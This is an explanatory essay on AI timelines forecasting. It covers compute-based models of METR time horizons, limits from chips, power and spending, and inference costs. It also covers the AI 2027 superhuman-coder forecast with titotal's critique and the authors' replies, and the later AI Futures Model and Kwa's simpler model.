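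Aschenbrenner's case for this decade depends less on the exact threshold. He argues that people should spread their uncertainty over orders of magnitude rather than years. Suppose someone thinks the requirement is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to ten orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4. If progress covers five of them by the end of 2027, there is a 50% chance of meeting the requirement by then. Aschenbrenner expects a "slow slog" after the early 2030s, when companies can no longer multiply their spending, chips are fully specialised for AI, and most of the available talent already works in the field.

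### Horizons in a compute slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect compute to METR's time horizons. In their model, the horizon depends only on effective compute, which gives

growth in horizon = γ × (growth in training compute + growth in efficiency).

Growth here means the yearly change in the logarithm. The constant γ is about 0.45, so a tenfold increase in effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

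Efficiency in turn depends on compute, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. With A for efficiency and E for experimental compute, the model assumes that

rate of change in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

A positive β means that improvements get harder to find, and λ is the payoff from more experiments. Dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. This is steady only when the two parts grow equally fast, so efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, then

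growth in horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in compute.

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the horizon. This result assumes that compute, not labour, limits research. Whitfill and colleagues state that this assumption rules out a loop in which AI researchers keep speeding up progress on a fixed supply of chips.

A test of the model compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families whose members share nearly the same algorithms. The logarithm of the horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently each model had used its compute. But the test covered only two families, most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the line flattened slightly at the top.

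The same framework implies efficiency gains of about 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 2x to 37x. It does not easily explain the faster growth in horizons since 2024. Horizons that double every four months grow 8x a year. With a γ of 0.45, that would require effective compute to grow almost 100x a year. If physical compute grows 5x a year, efficiency would have to improve about 20x a year. That rate is within the interval but far above other estimates, so the relationship between compute and horizons may have changed. METR also found that extra compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

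Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its spending to 2030, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. They forecast that agents will reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Harder targets are delayed more because more of the growth needed to reach them happens after the slowdown.

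Those dates are based on a seven-month doubling time. On the faster trends, agents would reach a one-month horizon in 2027, before the slowdown begins, so the slowdown would not delay them.

The following table shows what would happen if the exponential growth rate of compute halved on 1 January 2028, from 5x a year to about 2.2x (the square root of five). This would double the doubling time from then on. The projection starts from the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

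| Target at 50% success | 131-day doubling, no slowdown | 131-day doubling, slowdown | 196-day doubling, no slowdown | 196-day doubling, slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | June 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 | April 2028 |
| One work-year | September 2028 | June 2029 | January 2030 | February 2032 |
| Ten work-years | December 2029 | November 2031 | November 2031 | September 2035 |

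The slowdown delays a milestone by as much time as was left to reach it on the original trend when the slowdown began. A work-year horizon due nine months into 2028 would arrive nine months late, and one due in early 2030 would arrive about two years late.

These delays depend on efficiency growth slowing along with compute growth. If efficiency kept improving 3x a year, effective compute would grow 6.7x a year rather than 15x, and progress would slow by 30% instead of 50%. The nine-month delay would shrink to about four months. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that if the number of researchers kept growing at its usual rate, the horizon's growth would slow by 45%, making the delay about seven months.

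When the researchers assumed diminishing returns to extra compute, which the flattening in their data weakly supported, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. This projection already looks too pessimistic, because Claude Mythos Preview's 17.4-hour horizon is just over one doubling short of a 40-hour week.

### Chips, power and money

Growth in training compute could plausibly slow, because the supply of chips is growing more slowly than the compute used for frontier training. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. Epoch AI finds some signs that this growth is slowing further, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips.

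The leading companies have outpaced the supply by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. (Roughly half of it went to serving users in 2025, a larger share than in 2024, so the compute for research and training grew less.)

Frontier labs can't increase their share of the world's AI compute forever. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together held about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and their compute grew 4x a year while the world's total grew 3x, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the whole industry's.

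The largest training runs also need power and buildings. OpenAI's data centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025, and the company expects it to pass 10 in 2027. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so companies have to commit to much of the capacity for 2029 by 2027. Epoch AI reports that computing power at the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This is 3.3x a year, slower than the growth in training compute.

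Longer training runs account for part of the growth in training compute. Their duration has grown about 1.4x a year, but Epoch AI thinks runs of more than nine months aren't worthwhile, and expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027. If runs stop getting longer, compute growth would slow from 5x to about 3.6x a year unless companies build clusters faster or spread each run over several sites.

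Money may be the hardest limit. Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis put spending on AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading companies have no room left to grow within the industry, sustaining 4x growth would require total spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. In June, Epoch's *AI data centers* page projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money or draw on savings.

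Revenue could pay for more compute growth than seemed likely when Whitfill and colleagues wrote. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, and Anthropic's more than tripled in the first quarter alone. Epoch's dashboard describes the main trends as set to continue through 2030. In its May analysis, however, Epoch expects compute growth to slow unless AI transforms the economy, though it doesn't predict an abrupt stop. Even if spending stayed flat, companies would keep adding chips for years, and the chips would keep improving.

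### The boost from reinforcement learning

Progress could also slow while total compute keeps growing. Companies used little compute for reinforcement learning before 2024, so they could increase it very quickly without a much larger budget. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of training compute in one year and 10% in the next, while the total grows 5x, then compute for reinforcement learning grows 50x. Once its share reaches 50%, that share can at most double, and after that compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total.

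*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, uses this argument to predict that the doubling time for time horizons will lengthen from about three and a half months to seven. Progress would start to slow in 2026 and fully return to the old pace in 2027, but the earlier gains would remain. After two years at the faster pace, horizons are about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been, a gain equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

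If the slowdown came all at once at the start of 2027, extrapolating from Opus 4.6 would put a work-year time horizon in July 2029 instead of April 2028. A gradual slowdown in 2026 would delay it further.

The evidence for a slowdown is mixed. A commenter on the post noted that 80% time horizons seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, rise sharply with reinforcement learning, and return to their earlier slope after o3. The 50% horizons showed no such slowdown, and METR's November results were still close to the faster pace, though the return to a seven-month doubling time is not predicted until 2027. The post also allows for faster growth if new methods, such as models that keep learning after release, replace reinforcement learning as the source of quick gains, or if AI speeds up research.

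### The cost of running agents

METR tries to find the best performance a model can achieve, regardless of cost. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that forecasters are therefore extrapolating performance that may be too expensive to use. He divides the cost of running an agent on a task by the hours the task takes a person, then compares the result with a human engineer's rate of about $120 an hour.

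Every agent on METR's cost chart had a task length at which its hourly cost was lowest, and longer tasks cost more per hour. At that length, Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour and o3 cost $40. On the longest tasks they could manage, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour and o3 cost $350. GPT-5's cost rose from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks. At a 50% success rate, the hourly cost of successfully completed work is about twice these amounts.

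Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour. Ord concludes that part of METR's trend comes from unsustainable spending on inference, the compute used to run a model, and that practical use will fall further and further behind the trend. He calls the evidence moderate. The chart covers few models, he didn't plot cost against release date, and METR's price estimates for OpenAI's reasoning models may have been several times too high.

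Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord looked only at models that were the best available at release. The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls very roughly 5x to 10x a year as chips improve and smaller models learn from larger ones. For example, the cost of matching a score of about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, fell about threefold between April and December 2025. Epoch warns that these small models may do better on benchmarks than in real work, so the true fall in cost could be slower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also finds that the price of a given score has dropped very fast, though much of the progress at the frontier required more expensive models.

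Ord also claimed that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more training compute to match the benefit of 100 times more inference compute. He based this on the slopes of two charts that OpenAI published for o1. In one, 100 times more inference compute raised a mathematics score from about 20% to 80%, while in the other, 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from 33% to 66%. Epoch considers this too little data for a firm conclusion, since OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes and better training methods can make the slope much steeper.

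Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a larger task takes more compute, just as it takes a person more hours. Agents therefore become less competitive only if their costs rise faster than a human's for the same work, which is why Ord's hourly figures are more informative than total costs.

If Epoch AI's rates hold, high costs would delay practical use of agents but not prevent it. An agent that costs ten times as much as a person when it first reaches a given horizon would match the person's cost after 12 to 17 months. An AI company might use agents in frontier training sooner, because a mistake in a months-long run on thousands of chips can cost far more than the agents that might have caught it. But agents and training compete for the same chips, and Epoch expects a shortage that would raise the price of frontier models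 for long agent tasks.

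## The AI 2027 superhuman-coder forecast

AI 2027 came out in April 2025 and tells the story of a leading AI company that builds a superhuman coder in March 2027. In a separate document, Lifland and Jurkovic explain why they thought such an early date was plausible.

The AI 2027 timelines forecast uses two methods to predict when a superhuman coder will arrive. The first, time-horizon extension, continues METR's trend until it reaches the horizon a superhuman coder would need. The second, benchmarks and gaps, starts with the date when agents are predicted to saturate RE-Bench, then adds time for each way in which the real job is harder. Both methods simulate the future many times, drawing the inputs at random from ranges the forecasters chose. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch also made forecasts, using only the second method. All the forecasts assume that no catastrophe, supply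 disruption or deliberate slowdown interrupts AI development.

### Extending the time horizon

The table gives the inputs, with 80% intervals.

| Input | Central estimate | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon at 80% success (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 15 minutes | None |
| Required horizon, Lifland | 10 years of work | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Required horizon, Jurkovic | 1.5 months of work | 16 to 4,000 hours |
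| Doubling time | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Time added to make agents fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Time subtracted because companies have better models in-house | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

The doubling time is a compromise between 7 months for METR's trend since 2019, 3.5 months for its trend since 2024, and 2.5 months for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

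Lifland thought a six-month horizon would be enough for a superhuman coder if the tasks came from real work and the best programmers set the times. He raised the requirement to ten years to allow for METR's tidier tasks and slower testers. Jurkovic noted that the testers had a horizon of only about 90 minutes on METR's measure, so an AI might overtake people at many coding tasks long before it could do a year-long project.

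Lifland gave 45% weight to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to growth that slows down. Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%. In the superexponential case each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and in the slowing case it takes 10% more.

The central estimates give the following dates, counting from April 2025 and ignoring any help from AI in doing the research.

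| Growth | Jurkovic | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | March 2029 | August 2031 |
| Superexponential | December 2027 | July 2028 |

Lifland's required horizon is more than 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. This difference delays the superhuman coder by 29 months if growth is exponential, but by less than eight months if it is superexponential.

The simulation then accounts for AI speeding up its own development. Lifland and Jurkovic assume that half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more compute, and that AI assistance speeds up only the algorithms. In Lifland's central case, AI makes algorithmic progress about 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast (5.5 for Jurkovic) once the superhuman coder arrives. With algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast and compute growth unchanged, overall progress is (8.5 + 1) ÷ 2, or 4.75, times as fast.

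With this adjustment, Lifland's median from the full simulation was August 2027, earlier than either of his dates in the table. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much AI helps researchers before anyone has a superhuman coder.

### From RE-Bench to a superhuman coder

Lifland trusts the benchmarks-and-gaps method more because it estimates the obstacles separately instead of combining them in a single required time horizon. The method starts by forecasting when RE-Bench will be saturated. Lifland and FutureSearch put this between September 2025 and January 2031, and Jurkovic between August 2025 and November 2026.

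Each gap adds a requirement to the ones before it. The forecasters estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of AI progress, and the simulation shortens the total as AI speeds up research.

| Gap | What the AI must now handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Projects of about a month, with clear instructions and automatic tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
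| Engineering complexity | Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Feedback loops | Vague goals and no tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that have to work together | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialization | The exact projects AI companies work on | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
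| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Other | Obstacles nobody has thought of | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
| Sum of central estimates | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums are slightly lower than the median total time, because any gap could take several years longer than expected but only a few months less.

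The time-horizon gap has the most data behind it. Lifland's ranges imply that agents will have an 80% time horizon of about 2.7 hours when they saturate RE-Bench, and that a superhuman coder needs one of about 89 hours, which is five doublings longer. At three months per doubling, that would take 15 months, close to the simulated medians. But the three-month figure is a guess. It is shorter than the 4.5 months used in the other method, partly because the trend might have sped up by the time agents saturate RE-Bench.

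Most of the other gap estimates are based on much less evidence. For engineering complexity, Lifland treated the larger codebases as a fourfold increase in difficulty, which is two doublings, or six months. He cut this to three months because nothing else about the tasks would get harder.

To estimate the feedback-loops gap, he started from how much worse agents do on RE-Bench when they can't make many attempts and keep the best. He scaled this up to cover vaguer work, scaled it down for skills the agents would already have gained, and asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the ranges. Jurkovic's reasoning about the same gap implied roughly 6 to 12 months, and he found that agents' success on METR's messier tasks lagged 7 to 15 months behind their success on the tidier ones. Yet his central estimate was three months, partly because he thought training on easily checked tasks might carry over to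 other work.

The parallel-projects gap covers the work closest to running frontier training. Lifland and Jurkovic give the example of connected pipelines for large-scale training, experiments and data analysis. They estimate that closing the gap would take little more than a month, because an AI that can handle month-long projects and huge codebases would already have most of the necessary skills. They may be right, but RE-Bench scores can't confirm it because the benchmark contains no similar work.

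Lifland later found a mistake in his estimate for cost and speed. He had considered how quickly agents become faster and cheaper, but should have considered how quickly a company could have both faster agents and more of them. He counts an agent 30 times as fast as equivalent to 900 ordinary ones, because splitting work among many agents is inefficient. Having 30 times as many agents at that speed therefore amounts to a 27,000-fold increase in labour. The corrected estimate is about nine months using RE-Bench data, or nearly two years using Epoch AI's price data, up from 6.9 months.

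### The April 2025 results

| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | None |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

These are medians with 80% intervals. The last row also accounts for factors the simulations omit, such as geopolitics and the state of the economy, and all three of its forecasts are later than those from the simulations alone.

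None of the forecasters had an overall median of 2027. The scenario's date came before the simulations. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, had a median of 2027 for AGI when the team began the first draft in January 2024. The simulations later put 2027 among the most likely single years. In these distributions, the most likely year comes well before the median because the superhuman coder can't arrive much earlier than 2027 but could arrive decades later.

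### Why FutureSearch reached 2032

FutureSearch used the same structure and RE-Bench saturation dates as Lifland, and its time-horizon gap was five months shorter. But its other six gaps add up to 62 months, compared with Lifland's 24.5. Feedback loops account for 12 months of that difference, unknown obstacles for nine, engineering complexity for eight, and cost and speed for nearly seven.

The FutureSearch forecasters doubted that success on RE-Bench would carry over to work that isn't scored. On RE-Bench, agents checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked 3.4 times. Much of the agents' success came from adjusting the starting settings until the score improved, which isn't possible without a score. In a company, an AI would also have to weigh the changing and often unstated wishes of dozens of people.

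On engineering complexity, AI 2027 suggested that an AI might have to understand a million lines of code to make the right changes, and that companies might struggle to generate training data that complex. It estimated that closing the cost gap would take about 10.5 months if agents only had to become 30 times cheaper and prices fell 50-fold a year. This would rise to about 29 months if agents started near human prices and at five times human speed, and prices fell only tenfold a year. Its central estimate was 13.5 months.

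The simulation probably widened the disagreement. It halves the growth of compute from 2029 and slows the growth in the number of researchers from about 2028, so a forecast that assumes larger gaps has more of the work left when progress slows. Neither set of estimates is based on much data, and the two medians differ by three or four years mostly because the forecasters' judgements differ.

### A curve that barely depends on where it starts

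In June 2025 a physicist writing as titotal published a long critique of both methods after reviewing the code and the write-up. The AI Futures Project posted a short reply at the time and a full one in December, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It also paid titotal $500 for finding errors.

titotal objected most strongly to the superexponential curve. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, it reaches an infinite horizon after 45 months, in January 2029. The starting horizon makes no difference to that date. Suppose AI agents in April 2025 had managed only tasks of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. Under exponential growth, they would reach Jurkovic's required horizon more than 13 years later than in his forecast. Under this curve, they would reach it only 15 months later. A Reddit user who changed the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds in the authors' code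 found that the most likely date was still in 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because it thinks doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, not as time passes. An AI with such a low starting horizon would be much earlier on the curve, where a doubling would take about 16 years under the same 10% rule.

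That answers the nanosecond example but not the more practical worry that the forecast depends heavily on the 10% reduction per doubling. A 5% reduction would move the infinite horizon to October 2032, and a 15% reduction would move it to October 2027. The original simulations used exactly 10% whenever they used this curve. titotal found it strange to attach no uncertainty to one of the most influential numbers in the forecast, and the authors gave no specific reason for choosing it.

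Lifland later tried to check the number against his own programming experience. He estimated how much easier it gets to quadruple the horizon as tasks become longer, without knowing what reduction per doubling his answers implied. Comparing hours with weeks gave about 7%, and comparing weeks with years gave about 30%. He concluded that the curve was too aggressive for short tasks relative to long ones, but found no better curve that was equally simple.

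The authors conceded that their case for superexponential growth had been underdeveloped. They also withdrew one argument for it, that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that earlier releases would make progress look faster than it was. Even so, by December they thought superexponential growth deserved more weight than the original 45%, mainly because of the theoretical arguments about infinite horizons and general planning skills. titotal doubts that long tasks get easier in this way for language models, because they have far more examples and tutorials to learn from for short tasks than for year-long ones.

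### The fit to past data

titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it could reproduce the past. It gave a research speedup of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that AI tools had slowed research down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster between 2022 and 2024. The time horizons looked wrong too. With Jurkovic's central estimates, the superexponential curve didn't match METR's measurements of earlier models, and the exponential curve matched them only loosely.

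The authors traced much of this to a bug. The code was supposed to raise the speedup gradually from 1.1 to 8.5 as the superhuman coder approached. Lifland meant it to interpolate between the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, but it interpolated between the full multipliers. Halfway through, the two versions give

intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

actual: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06.

The model therefore had AI speeding up research too much, too soon. Fixing this moved the median forecast nine months later. It also made the superexponential curve fit METR's past measurements much better, though the AI Futures Project admits this was partly luck, since nobody had tested the fit before publication. The exponential curve fitted the earliest models worse than before, as the project expected, because a 4.5-month doubling time is much shorter than the long-run one.

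Even a good fit to METR's data wouldn't show that a forecast is right. titotal fitted two curves to the data, each with three parameters, and they matched it almost equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each defensible depending on which data points one trusts. Five put the superhuman coder between 2026 and 2035, and the sixth never reached it. The forecasters agreed with this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog.

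New measurements could also be read in more than one way. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. That implies a doubling time of about seven months counting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, or a little over five counting from April, when the simulations started. (The reply's figure of four comes from counting one month too few.) By December the forecast's central estimate of the doubling time had risen from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6. In January 2026, METR's TH1.1 suite gave a doubling time of 131 days for the trend since 2023, close to the original 4.5 months.

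### The RE-Bench curve

Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve to the best RE-Bench scores and chose its ceiling mostly by judgement. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the fitted curve was already close to its maximum in early 2025, which implied that agents would never reach 1.5, the score that counts as saturation. titotal didn't believe this result, but used it to argue that the data couldn't locate the ceiling.

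The authors replied that a fit with such a low ceiling deserved no weight, because the reference solutions already scored 1.0 and better ones were clearly possible. This is a good reason to reject titotal's curve, but it also means the date depended as much on a judgement about achievable scores as on the trend.

titotal had a more damaging finding, which was that the simulation didn't use the logistic curve at all. The forecasters had entered their own dates for saturation. The curve's 80% interval ran from early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's ran to 2031 and Jurkovic's began and ended a few months earlier than the curve's.

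The AI Futures Project defended using judgement to adjust a fitted curve. Lifland, for example, thought the curve made saturation look too certain. The project also noted that the write-up had listed the adjusted dates, but accepted that it should have explained the adjustment more clearly.

The forecasters agreed with titotal that the RE-Bench step had little purpose. The method estimates when agents will saturate the test, then relies on guesses for their time horizon and doubling time on that date, although METR was already measuring both. The method also used a faster doubling time after saturation, even in simulations meant to keep it constant. The forecasters blamed time pressure and left RE-Bench out of their next model.

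### The publicised graph

AI 2027's website showed METR's data alongside a steep curve reaching the superhuman coder in 2027. Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander shared versions of the graph. When OpenAI released new models soon afterwards, both presented the models' time horizons as consistent with the prediction, though Kokotajlo added that it was far too early to tell.

titotal established that the curve didn't come from the forecasting model. Its caption described each doubling as 15% easier than the last, while the model used 10%. The graph also left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which would have made the fit look worse, and initially placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15.

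The authors apologised and said they had meant the curve as a simplified illustration of the scenario. They later discovered that it wasn't the curve they had intended, because the code applied the 15% to doublings of the horizon's logarithm rather than of the horizon itself. The published curve rose unusually fast in 2025 compared with the model's own simulations, but reached a similar level by early 2027.

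They still thought titotal was making too much of it. A typical simulation had lower horizons for 2025 than the published curve, so the new results would have looked like stronger evidence for an early date if compared with the real model. That is a fair point about the speed of progress, but as they acknowledged, a few months of fast growth provides very little evidence about whether each doubling takes less time than the last.

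### How the dates changed

Lifland had already revised both methods in May 2025, largely at the suggestion of another critic, Peter Johnson. The biggest change was to account properly for diminishing returns to research, which added 13 months to the time-horizon-extension forecast and eight to the benchmarks-and-gaps forecast. He also made superexponential growth more likely to begin at longer horizons, so only a quarter of the time-horizon simulations started with it. The table shows his medians and 80% intervals.

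| Version | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | August 2027 (October 2025 to 2039) | December 2028 (December 2025 to after 2050) |
| May 2025 | February 2029 (April 2026 to 2052) | March 2030 (February 2026 to 2095) |
| May 2025 with the speedup bug fixed | November 2029 | Not given |

Together the corrections delayed the time-horizon median by 27 months and reduced the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The authors stress that a 30% chance is still a serious possibility, which is what they had set out to argue. But the median is a weak basis for choosing between 2027 and 2030, because it moved by more than two years when reviewers checked the code and assumptions.

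The corrections were one reason Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, according to the AI Futures Project. He had expected AGI about a year after the superhuman coder.

titotal and the authors never agreed on whether such a model is worth having. titotal thinks people shouldn't base major decisions on one without strong theory or a record of fitting the data, and recommends plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The authors answer that people have to make some assumption about the date anyway, for instance when deciding whether to spend years at law school, and that a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone. For their next model they kept the time horizon, replaced the list of gaps with a single optional one, and treated the ability to choose experiments separately from the ability to code.

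## The AI Futures Model and its revisions

The AI Futures Project published its next model, the AI Futures Model, at the end of December 2025. Run once with Lifland's central estimates, it predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031. AI 2027's time-horizon method, also run once with central estimates, predicted one in January 2027 assuming superexponential growth, or September 2028 assuming exponential growth. The forecasters revised their dates three times in 2026, each time to earlier ones, and by November they thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

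### How the model works

The model follows one leading AI company. It uses projections of the company's compute and research staff to calculate how fast the company's algorithms improve. Compute and algorithms together give the company's effective compute, which determines what its AIs can do.

The first step makes the time horizon depend on effective compute instead of the date, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model. The forecaster chooses the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, which Kokotajlo originally set at three years of work. The model extends the trend to find how much effective compute that horizon requires, and the automated coder arrives when the company has that much.

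The second step accounts for AIs doing part of the coding before they can do all of it. The model adds the work of human programmers and AI agents into total coding labour. More coding labour lets researchers implement experiments faster and find better algorithms sooner. Better algorithms raise effective compute, which lets the AIs do more of the coding. Experiments also need compute, and improvements get harder to find, which limits this feedback loop.

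Researchers disagree about how strong this loop is. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that speeding up labour about fivefold would double the pace of AI progress, and gives the AI Futures Model's figure as about eight. METR guessed 3.5 in a July 2026 note. Anthropic's estimate was about 40, roughly ten times the uplift it observed. These figures don't all use the same definition of labour, but that can't explain such a wide gap.

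The third step automates research taste. The time between the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AIs' taste is when coding is automated, and how quickly that taste improves. To estimate the rate of improvement, the AI Futures Project looked at how fast AIs had moved through the human range on other measures. When the AIs' taste matches that of the best human researcher, the company no longer needs human researchers.

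After that, progress could accelerate sharply or stall until more chips arrive. If research taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of uplift would take 20% longer than the last in the model's central case, though in 38% of simulations each doubling would be faster than the last. More compute would also speed up progress.

As with AI 2027, the forecasters run many simulations. They say only some of the parameter values are based on data and the rest are guesses.

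### Why the dates moved later

The new model's date for the superhuman coder is about five years later than the old superexponential one. The AI Futures Project attributes the difference to four changes:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
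| Treating experimental compute as an input to research | 1 year |

Part of the first change comes from correcting an assumption about diminishing returns. In the old model, AI that permanently doubled research output also permanently doubled the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. In the new one, efficiency grows twice as fast at first, but its growth then slows as the remaining improvements get harder to find. The rest of the change comes from lower estimates of uplift in the years before full automation. About half of that reduction came from fixing the interpolation bug, and half from replacing an interpolation method that was too optimistic even without the bug.

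Only 0.6 of the five years clearly came from new measurements, which showed the 80% time horizon growing more slowly than the forecasters had expected. The project agrees that changes to the model mattered more than new evidence. Most of the shift would therefore have happened even if no company had released a new model in 2025, though this doesn't show whether the later dates are right.

Lifland's simulations gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, but he moved his own forecast back to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. The April update gives his previous median as early 2032. He was glad to have made a similar adjustment to the AI 2027 forecast.

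### How much harder each doubling becomes

The model's most contentious parameter, *d*, is the ratio of the extra effective compute needed for each doubling of the time horizon to that needed for the previous doubling. A *d* of 0.9 corresponds to the 10% reduction per doubling in AI 2027's model, a *d* of 1 gives exponential growth, and a value above 1 slows the trend.

The effect is large because the automated coder was so many doublings away. Suppose the 80% horizon was 30 minutes at the end of 2025 and the requirement is three work-years, or 6,000 hours. That is 13.6 doublings. If the first takes 5.5 months and effective compute grows steadily, the wait in months is

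5.5 × (1 − *d*^13.6) ÷ (1 − *d*),

or simply 5.5 × 13.6 when *d* is 1.

| *d* | Date of the automated coder |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | Late 2028 |
| 0.90 | Mid-2029 |
| 0.95 | Mid-2030 |
| 1.00 | Early 2032 |
| 1.05 | Mid-2034 |
| 1.10 | Early 2038 |

This simplified version leaves out AI assistance, which would bring the dates forward, and the expected slowdown in compute, which would push the later dates back further. According to Kwa, changing only the parameter in the full model can move the automated coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2050.

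Kokotajlo also tested switching from superexponential to exponential growth. With his other parameters unchanged, this delayed his forecast for an automated coder by five years, to 2034. Exponential growth with a four-month doubling time gave 2030. A forecaster who rejects superexponential growth can therefore still get an early date by assuming the recent trend will continue.

In December, Kokotajlo leaned against reading the faster trend since 2024 as a sign that *d* was below 1. Other benchmarks had sped up as well, and the argument for superexponential growth doesn't apply to them. He thought a temporary boost from reinforcement learning was a more likely cause and that progress would probably slow within a year or two.

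### Kwa's simpler model

Kwa published *A simpler AI timelines model* in February 2026. He thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine *d* precisely, and that even rough estimates of uplift would constrain the date better. His model doesn't use a time horizon and has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model.

It tracks the fraction of AI research and development that AI has automated, *f*. If the AIs do their share almost instantly, people only have to do the rest, and the same staff can produce

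1 ÷ (1 − *f*)

times as much. Automating half the work doubles their output, automating 90% multiplies it by ten, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The fraction rises along an S-curve as effective compute grows. The extra labour produces better algorithms, with diminishing returns and a need for experimental compute, and these raise effective compute again.

Kwa's median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development was late 2032. He chose cautious assumptions, namely that AIs never automate all of the work and that doing more of the automated tasks can't make up for a shortage of human work on the rest.

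The AI Futures Model's S-curve for coding levels off above 100%, so in the model AIs can eventually do every coding task. The project considers it unrealistic that people would always be better at some important ones. That seems right in the long run, but the forecasts are about the next few years, when a few hard-to-automate tasks could matter a great deal. If people still had to do 5% of the work, output could rise at most 20-fold, however fast the AIs were.

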